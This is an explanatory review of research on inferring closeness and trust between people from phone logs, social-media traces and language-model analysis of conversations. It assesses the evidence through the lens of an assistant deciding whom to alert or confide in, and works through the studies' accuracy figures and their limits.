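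Participants rated closeness by answering four questions on matters such as general closeness, the amount of social interaction and willingness to borrow money, so the ratings contain a little of what this report calls trust. Dwarakanath and colleagues added up the answers and counted a tie as strong if the total reached 80% of the maximum, which gave 72 strong ties and 177 weak ones. The model was 76% accurate with a kappa of 0.42, compared with 71% accuracy for calling every tie weak. It found 64% of the strong ties, and its other scores imply that only about 54% of the ties it labelled strong were strong. When the researchers raised the threshold to 90% of the maximum, only 38 ties qualified. Accuracy rose to 80%, but calling every tie weak would have scored 85%.

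The model found only a third of the strong ties when it used messages alone. Relatives and work contacts tended to phone, while friends and people from hobbies tended to send messages. An assistant that reads chats but not call logs may well therefore overlook family.

Eight participants are too few for any of these percentages to be precise. The study was also easier than real life because participants could skip contacts who seemed uncertain or irrelevant. This matters for safety because the researchers' first example of such a contact is an ex-partner.

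### Sorting contacts by type

Other phone studies predict only the type of relationship between two people. Type is a poor substitute for closeness and a worse one for trust, since knowing that a contact is the user's brother does not reveal whether he can keep a secret. But an assistant could still use the relationship type to avoid some mistakes, such as sending a health alert to the user's manager.

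In *Show Me Your Phone, I Will Tell You Who Your Friends Are* (2015), Reinhardt, Engelmann and colleagues logged the calls, texts and emails of 19 young adults, mostly students, who then labeled 1,895 contacts. The best model sorted these into work, family and other social contacts with 86.8% accuracy. When the researchers used five types, separating friends from acquaintances and fellow students, accuracy fell to about 58%, with a kappa of 0.47. Chance was only about 21% by the formula above, because the researchers had evened out the group sizes. Relative to chance, 58% is therefore a better result than the 77% in the messaging study. In the original data, relatives were just 6% of contacts, and the model mistook most of them for friends.

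Kqiku and Reinhardt (2023), in *Lengthy Early Morning Instant Messages Reveal More Than You Think*, repeated the study in early 2021 with 25 people aged 18 to 65 in several European countries. For 15 of them they also collected metadata from WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, Telegram and Threema, this time in both directions. Their best model for distinguishing four types of relationship (family, friends, acquaintances and colleagues) had an F-measure of 79.4%, a score that combines precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two.

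That score is probably too high because of how the researchers balanced the groups. The 15 participants had 684 acquaintances but only 249 relatives, so they used SMOTE, which creates artificial contacts by blending the features of similar real ones. They did this before dividing the data for cross-validation. An artificial relative in the test data could therefore be a blend of two real relatives in the training data, which would make it easy to recognize. Of the 2,734 contacts in the test they report in detail, only 1,484 were real. Reinhardt and her earlier coauthors also added artificial contacts before cross-validation, so the same doubt applies to their 86.8% and 58%.

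The result also depended on who took part. Without instant messages, the model scored 78.1% for the 15 participants but 67.7% for all 25. Kqiku and Reinhardt suggest that the other ten participants' varied backgrounds may explain the drop.

Adding instant-message metadata raised the score from 78.1% to 79.4%, but the two scores cover different sets of contacts. The researchers' test without instant messages left out 108 contacts who communicated with participants only that way, so it covered 1,376 contacts instead of 1,484. The small difference in scores therefore understates what an assistant would lose without access to chats, because it would have no record of those 108 people.

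### Timing and regularity

A woman might call a builder 50 times during a three-week kitchen repair and her sister 50 times over a year, about once a week. The builder and the sister have the same number of calls but differ in the number of days with at least one call, which is at most 21 for the builder and about 50 for the sister. The times of the calls may also differ, with the builder's during working hours and the sister's on Sunday evenings.

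*Going beyond communication intensity for estimating tie strengths in social networks* (2020) compares timing measures with plain counts in a large set of mobile phone records. Many of the timing measures did better than counts. The best included the number of days with calls, the number of separate bursts of calls, the typical times of contact and how stable the contact was over time. Combining several measures worked best. The study had no ratings from users and instead checked the measures against neighborhood overlap, the share of two people's combined contacts that they have in common, which Granovetter expected to rise with the strength of a tie. Overlap is also high among colleagues who all know one another, so doing well on this test is only indirect evidence of closeness.

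Smaller studies that used users' own labels found similar results. Dwarakanath and colleagues found that the number of days on which two people communicated was more informative about tie strength than the number of calls. For very strong ties, the best single feature was the number of different channels the two people used. Kqiku and Reinhardt, who predicted relationship type, found that the most informative feature was the smallest number of calls in any week, which is above zero only if the two people spoke every week. Messages between 5 and 9 a.m. and calls between 1 and 5 a.m. also ranked highly.

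Timing could also help identify relationships that have ended. Dwarakanath and colleagues used the number of days since the last communication as a feature, and several of their other features covered only the previous 14 days. By those measures, the man the woman left in the spring would drop down her list within weeks if he had stopped writing to her. But her oldest friend, who speaks to her about four times a year, would usually have no calls in that period either.

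A longer record could distinguish the friend from the former partner, because it would show a few calls from the friend every year and a sudden stop in messages with the former partner. Apart from the 18-month student study, the studies that used people's own labels mostly collected data for three weeks to nine months. The friend would have about a 30% chance of appearing at all in an average four-week window. Wiese and colleagues found that most services do not keep long histories, so an assistant newly installed on the woman's phone may have a record not much longer than that.

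## Predicting trust itself

Very few researchers have checked predictions against what people say about trust. The most direct test is *NADAL* (Bati and Singh, 2021), which used phone metadata to predict whether one person would turn to another for a particular favor.

### Sickness, a loan and babysitting

For the ground truth, participants said whether they would ask a given person for help when sick, for a hundred-dollar loan, or for babysitting. Each of these three questions names an action, so the answers fit Hardin's formula better than a rating of closeness does. The answers are still hypothetical, since participants did not have to act on them.

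The participants belonged to a residential community of young families, where researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had collected phone data from about 130 adults for over a year. Bati and Singh had 58,554 calls, 17,369 texts and 474,340 Bluetooth records of nearby phones. Judging by their averages per person, 123 people had call records and 109 had Bluetooth records, but only 75 had texts.

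In the smaller of Bati and Singh's two datasets, 447 of 2,939 pairs (15%) were trusting. In the larger one, 165 of 13,163 (1.3%) were. The researchers asked about three favors but report only two sets of results, so their study can't show whether, for example, babysitters are harder to identify than lenders.

The basic model uses 23 numbers for each pair of people, and only three of them count the calls, texts and Bluetooth encounters between the two. The other 20 describe one person's general phone habits, such as total activity, the balance of incoming and outgoing calls, and activity by day and by night. An assistant would have trouble using those 20 to rank a user's contacts. If they describe the user, they are the same for every contact and can't produce a ranking on their own, and if they describe the contact, they come from a phone the assistant can't read.

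The study's new idea was to add the call, text and Bluetooth counts of two neighboring relationships, which brought the total to 29 numbers. This context could well help, because ten calls from Ann to Bea mean more if Ann hardly calls anyone else. NADAL is a neural network designed to use this information. Bati and Singh compared it with simpler methods, including logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and an ordinary neural network.

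They trained each model on 70% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Because trusting pairs were rare, they also trained versions on rebalanced data, using SMOTE to create artificial trusting pairs and then removing some examples near the boundary between trusting and non-trusting pairs. Unlike Kqiku and Reinhardt, they rebalanced only the training data, so every test pair was real and trust was about as rare in the test set as in the full dataset. However, they seem to have divided the data by pair instead of by person, so the results are probably weak evidence of how well the models would work for new users.

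### High accuracy from calling nobody trusted

The table gives the results with neighboring relationships included. The first row follows from the makeup of the test sets.

| Model | Accuracy, smaller dataset | AUC, smaller dataset | Accuracy, larger dataset | AUC, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling nobody trusted | 85% | 0.50 | 99% | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression, original data | 85% | 0.50 | 99% | 0.50 |
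| Logistic regression, rebalanced | 66% | 0.64 | 78% | 0.82 |
| Random forest, rebalanced | 62% | 0.69 | 95% | 0.79 |
| Ordinary neural network, rebalanced | 48% | 0.64 | 93% | 0.82 |
| NADAL, rebalanced | 62% | 0.70 | 95% | 0.93 |

Logistic regression on the original data did no better than predicting that nobody was trusted. In the smaller dataset, where 753 of the 882 test pairs were not trusting, it was right about 85% of the time, with an AUC of 0.50. After rebalancing, the ordinary neural network was wrong more often than right, but it was more informative than logistic regression. In the larger dataset, a model could be almost 99% accurate without identifying any trusted person.

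The AUC figures may somewhat understate how well the models rank people, because Bati and Singh probably calculated them from the models' final yes-or-no answers and not from their scores. If so, each figure is the average of two rates, the share of trusting pairs found and the share of other pairs correctly rejected. This would explain why rebalancing the larger dataset raised logistic regression's AUC from 0.50 to 0.82. Rebalancing mainly makes a model more likely to answer "yes" and should have much less effect on how it ranks pairs.

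In the smaller dataset, NADAL's elaborate design helped little. NADAL scored 0.70, compared with 0.69 for the random forest, and leaving out the neighboring relationships lowered its score only to 0.68.

The much stronger result, 0.93 in the larger dataset, probably comes from an easier task. About 130 adults can form at most 130 × 129 = 16,770 pairs, counting each direction of trust separately. The dataset covers 13,163 of these, so it must include many pairs of residents who barely knew each other. Telling a trusted friend from a near-stranger is easier than telling her from the other people in a user's phone. The test set also contained only 54 trusting pairs, so a few different answers could have changed the score noticeably.

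Even this model would produce mostly false positives. An accuracy of about 95% on 3,949 test pairs means roughly 215 mistakes. If NADAL found all 54 trusting pairs, every mistake would be a false positive, so it would have picked 54 + 215 = 269 pairs with a precision of 20%. If it missed any trusting pairs, its precision was lower.

### What an AUC of 0.70 means for one user

Take the woman with 100 contacts, 15 of whom she trusts, and give her assistant a model with an AUC of 0.70. Turning this into a list of names requires an assumption about the scores. A common one is that the scores of trusted and untrusted contacts follow two bell curves of equal width, with the trusted curve shifted upwards by d standard deviations. Then

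AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.70 gives d ≈ 0.74, so the two curves overlap heavily.

A cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of untrusted contacts is 1.28 standard deviations above the average untrusted score and 1.28 − 0.74 = 0.54 above the average trusted score. About 29% of trusted contacts score above the cut-off. The system flags 4 or 5 of the 15 people she trusts and misses the other 10 or 11. It also flags 8 or 9 of the 85 people she doesn't trust, so its precision is about 34%.

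The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, all with the 10% false positive rate:

| AUC | Trusted contacts out of 100 | Contacts flagged | Trusted contacts among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15 | 12.9 | 4.4 | 34% |
| 0.70 | 5 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 13% |
| 0.93 | 15 | 20.4 | 11.9 | 58% |
| 0.93 | 5 | 13.5 | 4.0 | 30% |

The number of people someone trusts depends on the favor. A woman who would ask 15 people for some kind of serious help may trust only five of them to look after a child. In that case, about seven of every eight people the weaker model flagged would not be among those five.

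A stricter cut-off does not make the weaker model reliable. If it wrongly flags only 1% of untrusted contacts, it picks fewer than two of the woman's 100 contacts on average, and half of its picks are still wrong. A looser cut-off finds more of the people she trusts but also wrongly flags many others. If the AUC of 0.70 does come from yes-or-no answers, that figure and the 62% accuracy together imply that NADAL found about 82% of trusting pairs in the smaller dataset and wrongly flagged about 41% of the others. At those rates, it would flag 47 of the woman's contacts, including 12 she trusts.

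### Using closeness in place of trust

Researchers have had more success predicting closeness than trust, so an assistant might reasonably use closeness as a substitute. The best support for this comes from Trapp, Wählisch and Schiller (2012) in *Bridge the Gap*. They recruited Android users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed data from 188 of them. An app read each participant's call and message logs and asked about up to 20 contacts. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they felt close to the contact, would trust the contact with sensitive information, and trusted the contact to want the best for them. The last statement is close to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence.

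Across 3,331 contacts, closeness correlated 0.80 with trust over sensitive information and 0.75 with trust in the person's good intentions. Trapp and his coauthors concluded that closeness and trust were largely interchangeable. Treating them as interchangeable may be good enough for their purpose, which was to help determine whether a phone should connect directly to other phones nearby.

The correlation of 0.80 is less convincing for an assistant that shares secrets. It leaves about 36% of the variation unshared. Participants also answered all three questions about one contact before moving to the next, which may have encouraged them to repeat the same number. Much of the correlation probably comes from easy cases, such as near-strangers who score low on everything. A list of contacts could include several people like the woman's indiscreet brother, who would score 5 for closeness and 1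 for sensitive information, and still show a high correlation overall.

According to the logs, participants had exchanged about 8 calls and 40 messages on average with the contacts they trusted most. The contacts they communicated with most tended to get high trust ratings, but ratings for those they communicated with least were spread much more evenly across the scale, so infrequent communication was a weaker sign of low trust. Wiese, Min and colleagues later found the same pattern for closeness.

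Trapp and colleagues then built a simple rule that flags a contact who exceeds any one of six limits, such as 13 calls or 35 messages. They set each limit so that 95% of the least trusted contacts fall below it. Of the contacts flagged, 62% had a trust rating of 4 or 5, and 11% had the lowest rating. The researchers emphasize that more than 80% were rated 3 or higher, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and few people would want their medical news sent to someone they felt neutral about. The researchers also tested the rule on the same contacts they had used to choose the limits.

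Contacts whom participants had already marked as favorites in their phones were rated higher, with 80% receiving a 4 or 5 and 5% the lowest rating. But only about half the participants had marked any favorites, usually around four. The rule based on logs also doesn't cover most of an address book. Participants had 249 entries on average, but their logs, which typically covered about three months, showed contact with only 32 people.

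Wiese, Kelley and colleagues (2011) studied 42 people's willingness to share information with their contacts in *Are You Close with Me? Are You Nearby?*. Self-reported closeness was the strongest predictor of willingness to share, ahead of the contact's social group. The kind of information also mattered, as participants were more willing to let someone know when the two of them were within a mile of each other than to reveal their location at all times. Closeness is therefore a sensible starting point for deciding what to share, but the closeness required should vary with the kind of information.

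Other work suggests that trust is distinct from closeness and has effects of its own. *Sensing, Understanding, and Shaping Social Behavior* (Shmueli, Singh and colleagues, 2014) reports a case study that predicted trust from phone sensors and network analysis, then examined how trust affected social persuasion. Trust was significantly better than closeness at explaining how much people changed their behavior.

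### Trust among ten dimensions

Deri, Rappaz and colleagues (2018) argue in *Coloring in the Links* that tie strength alone leaves out too much about a relationship. A person's ties to their parents and to a romantic partner may be equally strong but have little else in common. Strong ties with parents often bring financial help but rarely companionship, while strong ties with friends tend to bring the reverse.

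They proposed ten dimensions instead: similarity, trust, romance, social support, identity, respect, knowledge exchange, power, fun and conflict. Eight came from a review of 19 influential works in sociology and psychology. The other two, fun and conflict, came from asking 200 people online to describe their relationships in everyday words. Trust here means one person's willingness to rely on the other, which is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition. It is separate from support, because a friend who is very comforting may still not be someone to trust with a spare key. Conflict is also a separate dimension, whereas Granovetter's four-part sum leaves it out.

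Trust is hard to observe even when it has a separate label. In *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships*, Choi, Aiello and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognize the dimensions in sentences from Reddit, with an average AUC of 0.85. That score is based on whether outside readers thought a sentence expressed a dimension, not on whether the writer trusted the recipient. A con artist, for example, may express trust in a victim without feeling it.

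Choi and colleagues also used labels that people gave to their own relationships, which are closer to what an assistant needs. In an online game, 684 Twitter users described 5,217 ties by choosing one to three of the ten dimensions for each. These labels are useful for finding what stands out in a relationship, but a missing trust label is poor evidence of distrust. A woman who labels her best friend with fun, support and similarity has no choices left for trust, though she may trust that friend completely.

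The newest dataset of this kind also suggests that trust is hard to find in public writing. For *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026), 543 people labeled comments from YouTube, Reddit and Instagram. They chose trust comparatively rarely, but saw knowledge exchange in 38% of cases. When they chose trust, they often chose support too. Readers also disagreed about what a comment expressed. For example, men saw romance and fun in one Instagram comment, while women saw status, similarity and fun. Cercas Curry and colleagues treat such disagreement as real differences in perception, so a model trained on the majority's label may not match how a particular user and her friend understand each other.

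### Trust with money at stake

The studies discussed so far all rely on what people said or wrote. Bapna, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and the Strength of Ties in Online Social Networks*, instead measured trust by how much money people would risk on a named Facebook friend. They used the investment game, a standard experiment in economics. The sender receives $10 and chooses how much to pass to the receiver. The researchers triple that amount, and the receiver decides how much to give back. The amount sent measures trust because a sender who passes on all $10 turns it into $30 but may end up with nothing.

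In early trials, friends tended to agree privately on what to do. The researchers therefore had each sender make separate decisions about three randomly chosen friends, with $10 for each, then picked one of the three at random to play the rest of the game. They recruited players through university class lists and by inviting the players' friends, and analyzed 77 completed games.

For the average user, senders passed more money to friends with whom they had exchanged more wall posts. Having more mutual friends made no clear difference, and neither did appearing together in a recent photo. The result for mutual friends is surprising because they are a sign of a strong tie under Granovetter's argument, and they could also punish someone who cheated. A model with mutual friends but no wall posts explained 20% of the variation in the logarithm of the amounts sent, nearly all of it through background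 variables such as the players' sex and general Facebook activity. The best model, which included wall posts, explained 28%, so the posts added only about eight percentage points.

The pattern changed when Bapna and colleagues allowed for different types of user. All three traces were related to trust among people with fewer Facebook friends, but only appearing together in a photo was related to trust among people with many. The researchers suggest that people with short lists are choosier about whom they accept as friends, so mutual friends are a stronger sign of trust. This is plausible, and it would mean that a single set of weights can't suit every user. But dividing 77 games between two groups leaves little data for either, and the researchers describe the findings as preliminary.

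The game also tests only trust over small sums of money. A sender's trust that a friend will return a few dollars is weak evidence that she would trust him with a diagnosis, and she may send the money because she likes him and doesn't mind if he keeps it.

The evidence is mixed on whether trusted people deserve that trust. According to Bapna and colleagues, Binzel and Fehr (2013) had people play a similar game with friends and with strangers, and found that players judged their friends' trustworthiness no more accurately than that of strangers. But Bapna and colleagues also cite Glaeser and colleagues (2000), who found that people with closer social connections and longer friendships trusted each other more and behaved in a more trustworthy way.

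### General trust and trust between strangers

In *Trust Us* (2018), Bati and Singh tried to predict trust propensity, a person's general readiness to rely on others, rather than whom that person trusts. Fifty participants, mostly students at Rutgers University, let an app record their calls, texts and locations for ten weeks. They also completed a six-item questionnaire with statements such as "Most people are basically honest."

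The researchers say that propensity is not specific to a relationship. The woman in the example would get the same score whether the assistant was considering her oldest friend or her former partner, so the score cannot help decide which contact to call. It could still be of some use in setting a cut-off, since a wary person probably trusts fewer of her contacts, which would make the base rate lower.

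Many other studies predict which users of a website will declare trust in each other. A standard source of data is Epinions, a consumer review site where members could list the reviewers whose opinions they trusted. *DeepTrust* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) predicts trust from how similar two users are, and *Modeling Personality Effect in Trust Prediction* (Ghafari, Beheshti and colleagues, 2021) takes personality into account. *C-DeepTrust* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists decision making, the spread of information and product promotion among the uses of such predictions.

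These methods learn from explicit statements of trust, which most studies of phones and Facebook lack. But on a review site, those statements are about a stranger's judgment of products. A member may completely trust a reviewer's opinions on cameras without knowing his real name, and she would have no reason to want him alerted if she were in danger.

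## What language models can tell from conversations

A large language model can read the messages that most of these methods only count. A phone's log might show that the woman and her brother exchanged 40 messages in March. In those messages, she might recall a childhood holiday or ask him to keep something from their parents. The model may also find threats in the dozens of messages her former partner sends her each day, which a method that only counts messages would treat as a sign of closeness.

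A language model also needs no ratings from the user, whereas researchers had to fit the Facebook and phone models to people's own answers. It has learned a lot about families, friendships and offices from its training text, so anyone can show it a conversation and ask how the speakers are related, which researchers call zero-shot use. This would let an assistant make an estimate on the day the woman installs it. But the model can only use what it can read, so it would miss her conversations with her oldest friend, who always phones.

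### Twenty seconds of small talk

In *FriendBench*, published in July, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge from a 20-second clip whether two people already knew each other. They deliberately removed most of the clues that words provide. The test measures familiarity, which is a much lower bar than closeness or trust.

The clips came from Seamless Interaction, a public collection of recorded two-person conversations. Girard and colleagues chose 96 pairs. Half already knew each other as friends, relatives, partners or coworkers, and half were meeting for the first time. Every pair played the same ice-breaker game, discussing a choice such as being able to fly or being invisible. The researchers also balanced the two halves by recording site and by whether the speakers were of the same gender, so neither factor could indicate whether a pair already knew each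 other.

Human judges received a transcript, the audio, or the video with sound. Each format had 92 to 94 judges, who each judged about 32 clips. The models received nearly the same instructions. The researchers count 26 models from seven companies, but their list names about 14 distinct models, because they count the same model again when it is used in a different format or setting.

| Format | Average person | Majority vote of the people | Best model | Familiar pairs the best model recognized | Strangers the best model recognized |
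|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% (GPT-4o mini) | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Audio | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% (Gemini Pro) | 39.6% | 93.8% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 41.7% | 91.7% |

With transcripts, neither the people nor any model did reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. Even the best of the nine text results, 56.2%, is unimpressive, because if nine people flipped a coin for each of the 96 pairs, their highest score would average about 58%.

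Adding audio improved the scores of both people and models. Adding video improved people's scores further, but the best model's score stayed the same. The differences between the best model and the majority vote were not statistically reliable in any format. Only three of the 26 results were individually better than chance, all from Google models given audio or video.

### Discrimination and response bias

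GPT-4o mini called only 14 of the 96 pairs familiar and was right about 10 of them. It missed the other 38 familiar pairs. A judge can miss this many because it has trouble telling familiar pairs from strangers, or because it leans towards one answer whatever the evidence. Signal detection theory measures the two separately, as discrimination and response bias.

Let H be the share of familiar pairs that a judge calls familiar, and F the share of strangers that the judge wrongly calls familiar. Then

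d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. Discrimination, d′, is the same distance between two bell curves as the d in the earlier AUC calculation. The bias, c, is zero for a balanced judge and positive for one who favors "stranger".

GPT-4o mini recognized 10 of 48 familiar pairs and wrongly called 4 of 48 pairs of strangers familiar. A standard correction adds half a pair to each count and one pair to each total, which prevents infinite values when a share is 0% or 100%. The corrected hit rate is H = 10.5/49 = 0.214 and the corrected false-alarm rate is F = 4.5/49 = 0.092, with z values of −0.79 and −1.33. The model therefore distinguished familiar pairs from strangers only weakly (d′ = 0.54) and leaned strongly towards answering "stranger" (c = 1.06).

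Gemini Pro was almost as biased against answering "familiar" when given the audio (c = 0.86), but its discrimination was much better, at 1.21. If the bell curves describe the data well, requiring less evidence for a "familiar" answer would raise its accuracy from 67% to about 73% with the same discrimination. The human majority vote had almost no bias for audio and video.

The bias differed so much between models that Girard and colleagues doubt it reflects a sensible assumption that most recorded pairs are strangers. The text version of Mistral Large called 87.5% of pairs familiar, whether or not they were. Gemini 3.5 Flash favored "stranger" when given transcripts and "familiar" when given audio. An assistant biased towards "stranger" would mistake fewer strangers for familiar people but miss more familiar ones, which is safer for account access than for a crisis alert. A company could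 unintentionally reverse this bias by switching its assistant to another model. The researchers caution against using these models for consequential judgments about real people.

Fixing the topic made the text harder to classify than a private archive would be. In ordinary conversation, friends mention people and events they both know, while strangers ask each other what they do for a living. A question about flying or invisibility suppresses these clues, but the woman's phone may hold years of them. Her archive is harder in another way, because she knows nearly everyone in it. A model that could perfectly separate acquaintances from strangers still couldn't choose between her manager and her oldest friend.

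### Whole conversations and voices

More conversation does not help much if it contains few clues to the speakers' relationship. *Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 607 whole conversations from the same collection. The speakers knew each other in 441 of them, so always answering "familiar" would be 72.7% accurate. GPT-5 mini scored 67.7% from transcripts, and 71.2% when three copies of the model competed and a judge eliminated the weaker answers. GPT-audio-1.5, a model built for speech, scored at best 75.0% when given the audio as well.

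The models still detected some signal in the conversations. GPT-5 mini's macro F1, the average of the F-measures for the two answers, was 60.4%, compared with 42% for always answering "familiar".

The models did worse at identifying the type of relationship. Among the 441 familiar pairs, GPT-5 mini was right 42.6% of the time, though always answering "friends" would have scored 62%. It recognized 63% of the friends and a quarter of the romantic partners, but only 2 of the 102 pairs of relatives. The best variation, which prompted three copies of the model to reason as a linguist, a sociologist and a psychologist, recognized 11. An assistant with this weakness would rarely recognize that a contact was family unless someone said so.

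People also found these judgments hard. Guan and colleagues had 27 people judge a sample of 50 conversations. Those who read transcripts were 70.6% accurate on familiarity and 29.6% on relationship type, and they often disagreed with one another. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0% and 48.7% on the same sample. The recorded conversations followed prompts, so relatives may have had little reason to mention family matters.

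Voices seem to carry more information than these models extract. In *DyShip*, Sturges, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) trained conventional classifiers on nearly 580 hours of audio from the same collection. Their best single classifier distinguished familiar pairs from strangers with 87.8% accuracy on a test set of 607 conversations. Unlike the language models, these classifiers had learned from thousands of labeled examples.

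The best single classifier was 85.2% accurate at telling relatives from everyone else. If the test conversations are the same 607 that Guan and colleagues used, that is only about two percentage points better than always answering "not related". Another classifier got exactly the score expected from never calling anyone related, but its AUC of 0.91 shows that it ranked the pairs well. Its cut-off was in the wrong place, which is the same problem as Gemini Pro's bias.

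The voice results call for caution because the 607 conversations came from only 55 pairs, so a classifier that judged one pair correctly could get about 11 answers right. Sturges and colleagues could not identify what their classifiers were detecting. Unlike Girard and colleagues, they also don't describe balancing the recording sites, so differences in rooms or microphones may have helped the classifiers. If the results hold up, an assistant that could listen to calls might learn something about the friend who always phones, but it would need to record her.

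### Dialogue that reveals the relationship

*Are they lovers or friends?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 580 English and 567 Korean dialogues from the scripts of 60 films. Three people read each dialogue, wrote down the relationships it most strongly suggested, and marked those it ruled out. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched any relationship that at least one of the three had written down. On average, there were between three and four such relationships per dialogue.

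GPT-4o, from 2024, answered correctly for 79% of the English dialogues and 69% of the Korean ones. It gave an answer that the readers had ruled out for about 11% of the English dialogues. In a separate comparison with one attempt per dialogue, OpenAI's o3, from 2025, scored 81% in English and 74% in Korean. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 41% in English. Letting models reason longer before answering did not reliably improve their results.

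These scores are far better than those from the recorded conversations, but the task is also easier, because a scriptwriter has to let the audience know who everyone is. Two sisters texting each other don't need to state their relationship, so they are unlikely to write "my sister". That phrase is more likely to appear in a message to someone else, and the assistant then has to work out which contact it refers to.

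Language models can misidentify the relationship between two speakers and then give bad advice about what to disclose. In one scene, a police officer looking for a missing old man questions someone who says "that's my Dad" about another person in the room. Models from three different families identified the officer and the person he was questioning as parent and child. In a Korean scene, Gemini 2.5 Flash misidentified a shop assistant and a customer as mother and child. When Kim and colleagues asked it whether one should give the other a home address, it approved, on the grounds that people naturally tell their mothers where they live.

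Stereotypes caused other errors. Models mistook a parent and child for siblings because the two chatted casually about the child's crush. When Kim and colleagues told the models how intimate, formal or hierarchical each relationship was, the models gave fewer implausible answers. But GPT-4o then misread the relationship between a boss and a subordinate who were on close terms, even though the way they addressed each other made their ranks clear. A model could make the same mistake about the woman and her manager if they joke a lot.

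The models' mistakes also differ by language. The Korean word *eomeoni* means "mother", but people also use it for a friend's mother or an older woman, and the models often take it as a sign of a parent-child relationship. Kim and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's failures by hand. In Korean, 46% came from misunderstanding features of the language or culture, while the largest group in English, 37%, came from failing to combine several clues.

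A single conversation may also show only part of a relationship. The readers judged that 19% of the labels that applied to a whole film were irrelevant to the dialogue they were reading. An assistant that reads one work thread could easily miss that a colleague is also the user's cousin.

### Who is what to whom

Trust has a direction, so a model can correctly detect trust between two people but get wrong who trusts whom. For example, a patient may trust her doctor with a diagnosis while the doctor tells her nothing private. *Symbolic Thought* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 and two weaker models could list the relationships between the people in 19 texts, including biographies, news reports and stories.

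GPT-4.1 found 36% of the relationships, and only 31% of those it listed were correct. The task was demanding, with 160 possible types of relationship, but the models also repeatedly made the basic mistake of reversing a relationship, such as listing a character named Scott as both the child and the father of the same man. Worked examples and extra instructions did little to fix these errors. The models also often missed in-laws, who can be identified only by combining two facts, such as that A is B's wife and B is C's child.

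Zhao and colleagues added logical rules that detect such contradictions. Their system then retrieves the relevant passage and has the model choose between the conflicting claims. With these rules and others that fill in missing relationships, GPT-4.1's recall rose to 41% and its precision to 35%. An assistant could use similar checks on family ties. They would help less with trust, because two people can trust each other, distrust each other, or have one trust and the other distrust, all without contradiction.

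In another of their examples, a man with a drinking problem confides in a priest, who comforts him, and the man enters a treatment program on the priest's advice. Human readers labeled the priest a helper, while the models labeled him someone who had received information from the man. The models' label is accurate in a sense, but it leaves out what the man relied on the priest for.

Even when a model gets the roles right, the two people may see the relationship differently. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTS-Bench*, tested this with 191 videos. For each person, a model had to score how that person saw the other on six scales:

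- equal or hierarchical
- superficial or intense
- pleasant or hostile
- personal or focused on a task
- temporary or lasting
- cooperative or competitive

None of these is the same as trust, but separating intensity from pleasantness would help an assistant judge whether the woman trusts her former partner, since their relationship was intense and may now be hostile.

Each scale has five points, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5 chose the correct point 57% of the time on one set of videos and 59% on the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48% and 55%, and the best open Qwen3 model in the main comparison scored 35% and 41%. All these models date from 2025. One of the harder questions was whether a relationship was pleasant or hostile, which Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly only about a third of the time. Because a near miss counts the same as a complete reversal, these figures don't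 show how often a model mistook hostility for warmth.

GPT-5's lead may be partly artificial, because GPT-5 drafted the scores that served as the ground truth. Zhang and colleagues checked the drafts by hand and changed about 25% of the scores, but they acknowledge that their judgments may have stayed too close to the drafts.

They also replaced words that identify people's roles, such as "father" and "boss", with neutral placeholders. With only transcripts as input, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 31.4% to 29.0% on the first set and from 37.8% to 33.6% on the second. The model evidently used these words, but most of its modest performance did not depend on them.

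Conversations between couples and families in conflict are a good way to test whether models can tell intensity from warmth. *RESCUE-BENCH* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 191 excerpts from documentary series about couple and family therapy. The models did relatively well at recognizing what each person felt, but had more trouble recognizing one person's attitude to another and patterns such as one partner pursuing while the other withdraws.

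### Reasoning about trust between two people

Only one of these studies asked models directly about trust. In a 2025 pilot, Debnath and colleagues invented five conversations between a professor and a prospective doctoral student. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B how much the two trusted each other and why, and used the first author's answers as the ground truth. For two of the conversations, the paper compares the models' answers with the first author's on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 3 (a complete match).

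In the first conversation, the professor questions the student's research idea and asks for a better proposal. GPT-4o fully matched the author's answers on everything except the two people's willingness, where it scored 2. In the fourth conversation, where the student has missed a second deadline, GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma all matched the author's view that trust was now low, while Mixtral scored 1. GPT-4o also scored only 1 on security, meaning whether each person felt safe with the other, which may matter most when an assistant is choosing whom to alert.

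The fourth conversation required little inference about the level of trust, because the professor says outright that "trust is built on results" and that he is seeing a pattern of delays. Friends seldom discuss their trust in each other so openly, and a person who is afraid of her partner may take care not to write it down. The pilot's own design also left the direction of trust unclear. One question was how "the trustee" could gain more trust, but it didn't specify which of the two people that was, and some models answered for one person and some for both.

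GPT-4o also made up a request from the professor for a clear methodological approach. If an assistant similarly made up a friend's promise to help, that could affect whom it calls.

The pilot used a single invented relationship and judged models against one person's answers, so it can show that models discuss trust sensibly but not how often they are right. Its models date from 2023 to 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

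An assistant often learns about a relationship from what the user says, such as a complaint about her brother. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) compares models that hear about social events from a user with models that see the events directly. The models reasoned consistently worse when they heard about the events from a user. So even if a user tells her assistant a lot about her friends, its conclusions may be less reliable than if it had read her conversations with them.

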